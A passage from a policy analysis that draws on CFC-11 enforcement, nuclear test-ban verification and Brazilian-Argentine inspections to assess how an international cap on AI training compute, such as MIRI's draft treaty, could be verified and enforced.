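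China inspected its industry in late 2018 and 2019 and announced stricter enforcement. The authorities closed some illegal production sites, according to The Conversation (2019). They found far less production than the atmospheric data implied, so anyone relying on the inspections alone would have greatly underestimated the problem.

Global emissions nevertheless fell by about 18,000 tonnes (± 6,000) between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, roughly their level before 2013. Emissions from eastern China had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes from their 2014 to 2017 average. Scientists published these results in 2021, but the decline came before the COVID-19 pandemic, so the pandemic did not cause it.

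Stricter enforcement is the most likely explanation for the fall in CFC-11 emissions, but some of the decline may have begun before the first paper appeared. Emissions of two gases associated with making CFC-11 fell one to two years before emissions of CFC-11 itself, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 and 2018.

### What the stations could not see

Emissions began to rise around 2013. Scientists discussed the unexpected trend at conferences in 2016, but did not yet know whether emissions or atmospheric changes were responsible. They published the evidence for new production in 2018 and located a large part of it in 2019. Detection took about five years, and locating the source took about six. This was fast enough to avoid a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery, which takes decades. A developer could train several generations of AI models in five or six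 years.

The network also had geographical gaps. Gosan and Hateruma mainly cover the part of eastern China where about 35 percent of the country's people live. Up to 60 percent of the global increase could have come from elsewhere, and nobody has established where. The Conversation reported that the researchers called for more regional stations so that violations could be found sooner.

Even a complete monitoring network would measure only the CFC-11 that escapes into the air. Foam made with CFC-11 traps much of the gas and releases it over decades. Later estimates put unreported production at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018, far more than the rise in emissions. By 2020 this had added an estimated 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes to the world's foam, which leaves the size of the breach highly uncertain.

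Unlike ozone-depleting chemicals, computation leaves no trace in the air. Satellites and electricity records can reveal a data centre, but not how much computation went into one model.

### Breaches reported since 2024

Many recent cases concern hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products. HCFCs do less damage to the ozone layer, but members must phase them out too. According to the Ozone Secretariat, Israel reported in 2025 that it had exceeded its 2024 limit of 1.6 ODP tonnes, and said it was working on a plan to return to compliance. That limit equals about 29 tonnes of HCFC-22, the most common HCFC. Honest reporting reveals small breaches like this one, which atmospheric monitoring could never have found because the uncertainty in one year's global CFC-11 emissions alone is at least 1,500 tonnes.

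North Korea did not explain why its HCFC figures for 2023 and 2024 departed from its commitments, although the committee had urged it to. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the members have cautioned it in three decisions and warned that they might cut off its supply. They seem reluctant to go further. They also took no further action over Russia's export of 70.2 tonnes of HCFCs in 2009 to a state that had not accepted the relevant limits, because Russia had since tightened its rules (Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIII/27*).

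Eastern China was still emitting carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, in 2021 and 2022. This does not prove a breach, because the treaty allows companies to use carbon tetrachloride to make other chemicals. Outside measurement can detect a gas without showing whether someone produced it legally.

### Cheap substitutes and few producers

A common explanation for the Montreal Protocol's success is that the problem was unusually easy. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont, the largest, had about a quarter of the market, supported international limits from 1986 and could expect to sell the replacements. Consumers mostly wanted refrigeration and insulation, and did not much care whether these used CFCs.

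Cheap substitutes explain much of the phase-out's success, but not all of it. If substitutes had been cheaper everywhere, developing countries would not have needed a fund, and Russia would have closed its factories without help. Chinese foam manufacturers were still buying CFC-11 years after the ban, so for some of them it must have been cheaper or better than the legal alternatives. Substitutes made compliance affordable for most users, and funding and trade restrictions helped bring many of the others into compliance.

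At first, governments could monitor CFC production by watching a few large chemical plants. But companies smaller than DuPont can also make CFC-11, and later producers in China were so hard to find that inspectors missed most of their output. The production of advanced AI chips is now at least as concentrated as CFC production was in the 1980s. A compute cap that relied on this concentration would weaken if more countries learned to make such chips.

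Substitutes are harder to find under a compute cap than they were for CFCs. A refrigerator works about as well without CFCs, but a developer that wants the most capable model in the world cannot get the same advantage from a smaller one. Breaching the cap would still bring a large gain even if every state had access to good models below it. A fund might persuade countries without leading developers to join, for instance by paying for their access to AI services, but it is hard to imagine a payment large enough to persuade the United States or China.

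Trade restrictions look more promising, provided that the main chip-making countries belong to the agreement and outsiders cannot easily replace those countries' chips. The protocol's exemption for non-members that obey its limits would be worth copying, because a government unwilling to sign a treaty with its rivals could keep its access to chips by following the cap. But it would have to let others verify its compliance, since the CFC-11 case suggests that its own reports would not be enough.

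## Nuclear limits checked by rival states

The scientists who discovered the unreported CFC-11 had little to gain from accusing anyone, whereas rival states that check each other's weapons programmes have a strong reason to look for cheating. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union used seismometers, the instruments that record earthquakes, to estimate the size of each other's underground nuclear tests. Brazil and Argentina have sent inspectors into each other's nuclear plants since 1992. Rivals can also accuse each other wrongly. American officials spent years accusing the Soviet Union of breaches that probably never happened.

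### A limit of 150 kilotons

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It banned underground nuclear weapon tests with an explosive yield above 150 kilotons of TNT, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. His team raised the offer to 150 overnight because the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, would accept nothing lower. Seismologists could have monitored any of these limits, so the choice probably reflected what suited the American weapons programme.

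The limit did not apply until 1976, because the two governments first had to negotiate a companion treaty on nuclear explosions for purposes such as excavation. Meanwhile, the United States tested new warheads at two to seven times the future limit. The director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory later testified that these tests had supplied enough data for several new warheads, including the one for the MX missile, and that the United States assumed the Soviet Union had done the same. A compute cap announced two years ahead would invite a similar rush, and developers would keep the models they had trained before the cap took effect.

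Designers cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly, so the two sides agreed on how to treat accidents. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history by the Federation of American Scientists, reproduces their understanding that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as a violation, though either side could ask for consultations about them. The United States added that it would review each breach to make sure it was not part of a deliberate pattern. Nobody defined "slight", but the allowance covered only a few accidents, so neither state could openly treat 160 kilotons as the new limit. A compute cap needs such an allowance less, because a developer can count operations during training and stop before the limit.

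### From seismic waves to yield

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, and stations thousands of kilometres away record them. Seismologists average the readings into a magnitude, m, and convert it into a yield, Y, in kilotons, with a formula of this form:

m = a + b log Y

They obtain the constants a and b from past explosions of known yield. The Americans had used their own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, but the rock under the test sites differs. According to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of the energy, while the cold rock beneath the main Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan transmits it well. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan, so a is higher there.

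The American government kept its exact constants secret, but invented values show how much this matters. Suppose b is 0.75 at both sites, while a is 4.10 in Nevada and 4.45 in Kazakhstan. A 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × log 150, or about 6.08. An analyst who uses the Nevada constant calculates

log Y = (6.08 − 4.10) ÷ 0.75 = 2.64

and concludes that the yield was about 440 kilotons. An offset of 0.35 in a multiplies every estimate by 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, so a perfectly legal test looks like a flagrant violation. American scientists had known about the problem since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave 300.

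Individual measurements also scatter at random. In the 1970s American officials described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, which means that about 95 of 100 measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. Combining n independent methods, such as readings of different types of wave, reduces a random uncertainty factor K to

K^(1/√n)

Combining three methods that are each uncertain by a factor of two gives a yield estimate uncertain by a factor of about 1.5. But averaging does not remove the offset between test sites, because the offset shifts every reading from a site in the same direction. To correct it, seismologists need to calibrate the site with explosions whose yield they know from another source.

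The treaty provided for an exchange of such data once both states had ratified it, but the United States did not ratify, so the exchange did not take place until June 1988. American opponents of ratification complained that the United States could not measure Soviet tests well enough, yet delaying ratification also delayed data that might have helped. They still had some reason to doubt the data's value, because the original treaty gave the United States no independent way to confirm the yields the Soviet Union would report.

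### The American charges

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for the difference in rock. To avoid underestimating Soviet tests, it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested. In the example above, half the correction would still make a legal 150-kiloton test appear to be about 257 kilotons.

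From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Some accusers put the yields of Soviet tests between 260 and 800 kilotons, according to *nuclear test detection*, an article from the Geophysical Institute in Alaska. The article also describes a study by the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes, who found that the seven largest Soviet tests between 1976 and 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons.

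*The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, supported the accusers. It called any correction for the rock "at best an educated guess", but pointed out that tests in the same area share the same distortion, so analysts can compare them accurately without knowing the correction. The largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan had become markedly bigger about two years after the limit began. If the earlier ones had been at 150 kilotons, the later ones must have been above it.

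That conclusion depends on whether the Soviet Union was testing up to the limit in the first two years, which nobody outside the country knew. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that a similar pattern had occurred in the two years before the treaty. It also reported speculation that the Soviet Union had moved its larger tests from the Arctic to Kazakhstan. The office reproduced calculations by Sykes and colleagues in which the six largest Kazakh tests from 1976 to 1986 averaged 150 kilotons, and the highest estimate was 161.

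Even full compliance should produce a few estimates above the limit, because about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will measure slightly higher. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit, as did roughly the same number of American tests. Livermore's statistical study also found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit. This finding is more credible because the laboratory designed nuclear weapons and had an interest in continued testing.

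Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. This was misleading, because random error would make a 300-kiloton test measure 150 or less only about 1 time in 40. A 200-kiloton test would measure that low about 1 time in 5, but five in a row would all do so only about 1 time in 2,500. A state planning to cheat also could not know in advance whether a test would measure too high or too low.

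The Nixon and Ford administrations had reasoned similarly. They expected to detect any sustained programme of illegal tests and thought that a single hidden test would bring little military advantage. By the 1980s the Pentagon disagreed with the second point, arguing that Soviet warheads had become smaller and that even occasional tests at 300 to 450 kilotons would now be useful. This objection would be much stronger under a compute cap, because a developer needs only one illegal run to obtain the forbidden model.

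Van der Vink and Paine blame a conflict of interest for the long dispute. The American institutions that judged whether test limits were verifiable also opposed stricter limits on their own testing, so a Soviet breach, or even doubt about one, supported their case. Van der Vink and Paine were not neutral either. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that ran its own seismic project in the Soviet Union, and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so their article and that study are not independent sources. But Livermore's findings support them on the main point, and in 1990 the government softened its wording to say only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

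### Measuring each other's explosions

President Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration expected the method to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic methods could do as well at a calibrated site, without foreign technicians at every test.

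At yields near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable changes a CORRTEX estimate by about 50 kilotons. The method also needs advance notice and the host's cooperation, so it cannot detect a secret test. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that some people in the government regarded these limitations as virtues, because time spent on a method that was useless for policing a complete test ban made it easier to resist demands for one.

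In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site in the Joint Verification Experiment. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX reportedly gave readings of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The State Department said that the American test was within the limit, and it was probably right, since a true yield of 140 kilotons is well within the method's margin of error. But American officials had not made the same allowance for error when judging Soviet tests.

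Evidence from other countries helped to settle the technical question. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. A Norwegian station had recorded a type of wave that travels through the Earth's crust from four of them, and its readings matched the published yields to within 30 percent. Ringdal and Marshall (1989), a study published in Norway, used readings from a worldwide network to analyse 96 explosions at the main Kazakh site. Norway was an American ally, so its scientists had no obvious reason to favour Moscow. The American government refused to publish the yields the Soviet Union had supplied for the joint experiment, although Soviet officials had apparently agreed to their release.

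Independent scientists could make these checks because seismic waves cross borders. Computation sends out no such signal, so a state accused of an illegal training run would need a way to clear itself without revealing the model. Both sides would also need to agree on how to count compute before any particular breach was in dispute. The two states could also calibrate their monitoring equipment on training runs whose size both already knew.

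In June 1990 the two governments agreed on new verification rules that allowed CORRTEX-type measurements of tests planned above 50 kilotons and on-site inspections of those planned above 35 kilotons. The US Senate unanimously approved the treaty on 25 September, and it entered into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test on 24 October, so the new rules never applied to a Soviet explosion. Both states had apparently kept to the limit for 14 years while relying mostly on distant seismometers.

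The limit was also fairly easy to obey. Both countries had tested large warheads before it took effect, and they had less use for very large explosions as missiles became more accurate. In the compliance condition (p × q × F > g), the chance of detection was high and the gain from a breach was small. No court could fine a state for cheating, but a state that cheated risked freeing its rival to test larger weapons too. The treaty is therefore good evidence that rivals can monitor a numerical limit, but weaker evidence that they would obey one that required them to give up a decisive advantage.

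### Brazilian and Argentine inspectors

Brazil and Argentina each developed uranium enrichment in the 1970s and 1980s, partly in secret, and each had reason to fear that the other wanted a bomb. Relations improved after civilian governments returned, and in the late 1980s their presidents visited each other's enrichment plants. In July 1991 they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to verify that both complied.

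ABACC verifies that nuclear material is used peacefully, but it does not enforce a cap on the amount. A country may enrich as much uranium as its civilian reactors need, provided that it declares the material and nobody diverts it to weapons. If a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 400 and ships 300, inspectors check that it has 1,100 kilograms left, allowing for small losses and measurement errors.

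Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear facilities through a joint agency, ABACC. Each country nominates its own inspectors, who normally work in its nuclear industry and join ABACC for individual missions. They measure samples, compare the results with the plant's records, and install seals and cameras to reveal tampering between visits. Each country appoints two of the four members of ABACC's governing commission, and the agency's two top officials swap posts every year.

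According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the agency carried out 112 inspections in 2024, 17 of them unannounced, and made 61 visits to check the design of facilities. Inspectors spent 387 working days in Brazil and 156 in Argentina. The Brazilian total was unusually high because inspectors had to watch a power station move its used fuel into storage. In 2025 ABACC carried out 119 inspections and supervised 75 facilities. The agency's head, Marzo (2025), counts more than 3,500 inspections since ABACC began.

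The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, inspects the same facilities under a four-party agreement that took effect in 1994. The two agencies carry out many inspections together and share some cameras, but each draws its own conclusions. If Brazil and Argentina agreed to overlook each other's breaches, they would still have to deceive IAEA inspectors, who work for an agency that answers to many other governments.

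In a public dispute with the IAEA in 2004, Brazil refused to let inspectors see the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende. These fast-spinning machines concentrate the type of uranium used in reactors and bombs. The government said it was protecting a valuable Brazilian design, while some critics suspected it of trying to hide foreign technology. Under a compromise reached later that year, inspectors could examine the pipes and valves around the centrifuges, but much of the equipment stayed covered.

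The compromise was workable because inspectors mainly need to know how much uranium enters and leaves the plant and how enriched it is, which they can measure without learning exactly how a centrifuge works. Procedures have since become more routine, and ABACC has held a course at Resende where six of its inspectors and six from the IAEA practised them together.

ABACC concluded that Argentina and Brazil had both complied in 2024, but that finding does not by itself show how well the system detects diversion. Marzo describes the agency as independent of both governments. Neither can control it alone, but together they appoint its commission and nominate its inspectors. The IAEA's separate checks are the main protection against this joint control. ABACC also grew out of improving relations, so its success may be due as much to the two countries' desire to reassure each other as to reciprocal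 inspection.

### Collusion, false accusation and espionage

A national regulator may lose money, jobs or influence by finding a breach, whereas a rival's inspector may gain from finding one. The inspector is therefore more likely to look closely and harder for the inspected government to pressure. This advantage disappears if both sides profit from the same breach, as Japan and the Soviet Union did when they exchanged whaling observers. States with large AI industries might collude in the same way if they all wanted the cap to fail, which is a good reason to include inspectors from countries without such industries.

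When the two sides want to catch each other, false accusations become the greater risk. A developer has reason to underreport its computation, but its rival has reason to overestimate it, so the rival's estimate needs checking as much as the self-report does. If both reveal their methods, an outside body can at least see where they disagree. It may be able to treat the two figures as rough lower and upper limits, although honest errors could put the true figure outside that range.

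Inspectors can also spy on the country they inspect. In early 1963, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about military strategy, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, so inspections would have made cheating harder, but they would also have let each side gather intelligence. The governments disagreed about other matters too, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

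The War on the Rocks article draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the access needed to verify compliance can also reveal military weaknesses. This problem is greatest where legal and illegal activities share a building, as they would in American and Chinese data centres opened to each other's inspectors. Records of chip use could reveal how a laboratory works or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, and better software might extract more from the same records years later. The article therefore proposes that monitoring systems separate evidence of compliance from all other information, and that the inspected state be able to check what inspectors collect and keep.

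At Resende, covering part of the equipment served a similar purpose. But a state may refuse access either to protect a legitimate secret or to hide a violation, and inspectors often cannot tell which. States could reduce such disputes by agreeing before construction what inspectors may see and measure in a data centre, and by treating a later refusal of that access as a breach in itself.

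## Proposals for an international cap on training compute

Several groups have drafted agreements that would apply one compute cap to many states. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight such proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, written for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit. Four specify a cap, and the highest is a thousand times the lowest. The most detailed plan would take many decisions away from national regulators, but it lacks a good way to respond to a breach by the United States or China.

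### Four caps, a thousandfold apart

The lowest cap is in a draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The other three plans also date from 2025. They are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. Koopmanschap and Barten list their limits as follows:

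| Proposal | Bans training above | Lower level and what it triggers | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP: approval and monitoring | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP: licence | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100s), ban above 10^19 (about 10,000) |
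| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP: licence | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s), ban above 10^20 (about 100,000) |

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would have been illegal under the first two plans and needed a licence under the other two.

Three of the plans put a band of supervised training below the cap, and in each the cap is 100 times the level where supervision starts. They put the band at different levels, and the choice depends mostly on how dangerous one thinks present models are. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model. To leave a margin for better algorithms, they set their cap slightly below the compute used for strong models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Between 50 and 100 existing models were already above that cap. A cap of 10^27 FLOP leaves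 room for models well beyond those, provided a regulator licenses them.

Time also explains part of the gap. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP would, in a little over six years, allow developers to train models that take roughly 10^27 FLOP today.

Limits on computing speed can matter more than the cap on total compute. *A Narrow Path* proposes a limit of 10^19 FLOP per second. If this applies to all the hardware a training run may use, a developer would need at least three years of continuous computing to reach 10^27 FLOP, which is longer than most companies would wait for one model.

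### The MIRI draft

The MIRI draft is a full treaty text with fifteen articles and a commentary. It is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, until researchers know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other states would join. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was ready for such an agreement in 2025, and they describe their numbers as guesses that need more study.

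Each state would have to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, including its own. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the state would first send the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute to a technical body set up by the treaty. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing at the data centre. Either country's inspectors could refuse or ask for changes. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could monitor the run and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval.

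The draft sets a separate limit for models that already exist, banning further training that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Many of the strongest existing models are freely available for download, so governments can't stop people from using them, but they can try to stop large improvements.

The draft also settles some disputes about how to count training compute. A training run includes any computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so fine-tuning counts, as do large searches for the best training settings. Because computers can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, there is more than one way to count operations, and the draft uses whichever gives the higher total. It is less clear about whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU's guidelines include.

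To make the cap enforceable, the draft requires states to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. According to Scher and colleagues, such a cluster would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. States would have 120 days to find their clusters and list every chip, and would have to update the list at least every 90 days. They would need permission to move chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body had certified its destruction.

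The draft would require new chips to be tracked from the factory to a declared facility. Members could normally sell them to one another but not to outsiders, much as the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-members. The draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient, because such research would steadily weaken the cap. This ban is probably the draft's most controversial part, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike it too.

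### What national regulators would still do

National authorities would lose the power to approve medium-sized training runs by themselves. A French regulator that wanted to help a French company train a model with 10^23 FLOP would need American and Chinese consent. The default would also favour restraint, because a run could not start until both inspectors had signed. In the compliance condition (p × q × F > g), q is the chance that someone acts on a known breach, but at this stage the inspectors could block a run by withholding a signature, without anyone having to impose a punishment.

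National governments would still do most of the work of finding chips. They would have to require owners to report their clusters, and they would have to examine sales records, interview technicians and send the police when they suspected smuggling. They would also need an agency with the power to penalise banned research. A state that discovered an illegal training run would have to stop it and tell the technical body.

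That last duty formally leaves the regulator no discretion, but it applies only to runs the state discovers. A government that wanted an illegal run to continue could give its regulator too few staff to find it. Scher and colleagues recognise that a state might deliberately undermine its own search for chips. To make this harder, they encourage other states to use satellites and intelligence services, offer asylum to whistleblowers, and allow up to 20 inspections a year of suspected sites in each country.

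These measures bring in outsiders independent of the national regulator, much as Brazil and Argentina send inspectors into each other's nuclear plants. They would probably work best in countries without a seat on the treaty's Executive Council, which would at first include only the United States and China.

### If a state with a veto cheats

If the United States or China suspects the other of a secret training run, it first asks for an explanation, which is due within five days. If the answer is unconvincing, it can ask the Executive Council for an inspection. The accused state must grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision, but that decision requires consensus, so the accused state can block it as one of the council's two members.

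Under the MIRI draft, the accused state could also veto a finding that it had broken the treaty, and even decisions of the technical body, such as an order to pause a training run. The draft has no rule to prevent this. By contrast, the EU bars finance ministers from voting on their own country's deficit, and the Montreal Protocol's committee excludes a state from writing the recommendations in its own case.

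Any member with credible evidence of a serious breach may act alone, taking what the draft calls "Protective Actions", normally after trying sanctions and other peaceful measures. These actions could include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The council reviews each action afterwards, but a member with a seat on the council could veto any criticism of its own actions.

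A threat of this kind might deter a small state. It is much less credible between two nuclear powers, and carrying it out could cause the kind of disaster the treaty is meant to prevent. If one side breached the cap, the other would more likely start training large models too. Fear of that response may be the main thing holding the agreement together, just as fear of renewed testing helped sustain the limit on nuclear tests. It would deter a government that wanted the cap to last, but not one that expected to win a race.

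Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the main text. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters to shut them down permanently, or new chips could require a licence that several states must renew, so that the chips stop working if one state objects. Either option would come close to an automatic penalty, since a cheating government could not use a vote to keep its chips running. But both would require a government to let a rival switch off hardware that its companies, and perhaps its armed forces, depend on.

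Either government could veto a change to the cap, which protects it from being raised under pressure in one country but also makes it harder to lower. The head of the technical body could tighten the limits in an emergency, but only for 30 days without the council's approval. Because better algorithms make a fixed cap less restrictive, deadlock would favour whichever government wanted larger models. The research ban should slow algorithmic progress, but it is the hardest part of the treaty to verify because a small team can work on an algorithm with ordinary computers.

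### Plans that rely on independent regulators

*A Narrow Path* gives national regulators a much larger role. They would license training runs above 10^25 FLOP and could stop a project, withdraw a company's licence or, in extreme cases, dissolve the company. Under the plan, the regulators would be adequately independent of political decisions.

The obvious objection to relying on independent regulators is that China has none. Its agencies answer to the government and the Communist Party, and none could resist for long if leaders wanted a training run to go ahead. Local officials are often judged on growth and investment, so they would have their own reasons to protect a successful AI company. In the 2010s, some local governments in northern China understated industrial pollution, and enforcement improved after Beijing sent its own inspectors.

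That history suggests central control can help when local officials or companies are the problem. It doesn't help when the central government wants the breach, and a treaty between rivals has to plan for that case. The objection also applies to the United States, where President Trump abolished the American compute threshold on his first day in office and no regulator could have stopped him.

A treaty probably should not depend on national regulators being politically independent, although independence is worth having where a country can provide it because it makes capture by companies less likely. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some civilian nuclear plants in China, even though the Chinese nuclear regulator is not independent of the state. An AI treaty could similarly require competent national officials, complete records and access for outside inspectors, all of which are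 easier to check than political independence.

### What inspectors could check

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three jobs. Inspectors must ensure that monitored chips do nothing forbidden, that new chips go to monitored sites, and that no large stock of chips exists elsewhere. They expect the first two jobs to remain feasible even if the cap falls, but they expect finding hidden chips to become much harder.

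New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. TSMC makes most of the advanced processors, and the industry depends on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for high-bandwidth memory and on a single company, ASML of the Netherlands, for the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow chips from these factories through packaging and delivery to a data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. But China is developing its own supply chain, so the treaty would need inspectors there too.

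At a declared site, inspectors could compare the operator's account of its work with measurements of electricity use and network traffic. They could also rerun part of a declared training job with the same code and data and check whether the results matched. Training usually requires much more communication between chips than running a finished model does, which would also help inspectors tell the two apart. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, they could have the chips switched off.

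Some of the technology needed to enforce a cap on training compute is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods of monitoring or controlling chips and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least developed. Cloud companies' billing records are available now. Software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but in tests where nobody tried to disguise the workload. A secure meter inside the chip that counts operations would be far more useful for enforcing a cap, but it would take an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become common enough.

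The plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues depends on hardware of this type, because it includes chips that stop when they reach a permitted total. Such chips would enforce the limit without a regulator's decision, which would largely remove q from the problem. Until they exist, a treaty would need people on site. Ansari points out that even the current rules in Europe, the United States and Britain rely on companies' own compute figures, without an independent technical check.

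Ansari recommends equipment that reveals tampering, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use. This is probably a better standard for these devices than perfect security, but it depends on governments to respond when a seal is broken.

### Small sites are harder to find

Researchers at Epoch AI have tried to locate the world's large AI data centres using permits, company documents and satellite images. The sites they identified hold 15 percent of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips they count worldwide, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. That share is low for a treaty that depends on locating nearly all the chips, but the researchers looked only for large sites and had no legal powers. They could trace many more chips, 15.7 million, to the companies that own them. An investigator could also identify the owners of some of the other 4.5 million, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted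 for.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts of power, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. In the test behind this figure, a computer program recognised every site above 10 megawatts and none below. Smaller sites look more like other commercial buildings, and there are more of them to check. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

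The 10-megawatt figure comes from one public study with only four missed sites, so it is not a firm limit. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the study did not test how well satellites find deliberately hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The risk from hidden sites near the limit of satellite detection depends on the cap. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform 10^24 operations in about three days and 10^25 in about a month, but they need nearly eight years to perform 10^27. A cap of 10^27 would therefore be fairly safe from such sites, at least until algorithms improved. A cap of 10^24 would provide more protection against dangerous models if it held, but it would be much harder to police.

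The MIRI draft sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, several hundred times below the cluster size that satellites can reliably detect. Scher and colleagues expect this limit to be difficult to enforce. Sales records, electricity bills and reports from employees could reveal small clusters, but domestic authorities hold most of this information or have the power to demand it. The treaty would therefore rely more on national regulators for smaller sites, and regulators may have reasons not to look for them.

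Existing chips that inspectors fail to find could become less of a problem over time. If inspectors track all new chips, the hidden stock cannot grow, and AI chips usually stay in use for only a few years. But better algorithms would meanwhile make the remaining chips more useful for breaking the cap. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how well the research ban slows algorithmic progress.

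Koopmanschap and Barten study only technical questions. They do not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what would happen if either found a violation. The evidence from whaling and deficits suggests that these are the issues most likely to make a cap fail.

### Audited reports of compute use

A more modest proposal would require companies to publish regular reports on how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers. Lifland (2026) proposes this in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, written for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. Outside auditors would check the figures, ideally with government support.

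Lifland argues that nearly any limit on AI development needs such reports. An auditor has to confirm both that the chips it can see are used as the company claims and that the company has no others. Without the second check, a company could comply at the sites it shows to auditors and do forbidden work elsewhere. This applies both to a cap on training runs and to a rule that delays a company's internal use of a finished model.

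He also thinks restricting only large training runs would be a mistake. Researchers would keep finding better methods, and when someone allowed a large run, all those improvements would arrive at once. He would prefer to limit the share of compute that companies use for AI research, for instance to 10 percent. The MIRI draft addresses the same problem by banning certain research. Compliance with a compute limit seems easier to measure than compliance with a research ban, though the limit would slow progress instead of stopping it.

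A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, described how the reports might work. A company would record every job its chips perform, with the person responsible, the type of chip and the hours used. It would convert use of different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs into categories. About every two weeks, it would publish the totals, an estimated error rate and short descriptions of about 30 projects that supposedly do not make AI more capable. In their example, a company cuts the share of compute spent on improving capabilities from about two thirds to 20 percent.

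The 30 projects would be drawn at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Suppose that work that does make AI more capable accounts for 10 percent of the compute in the supposedly harmless category. The chance that a sample of 30 includes some of it is

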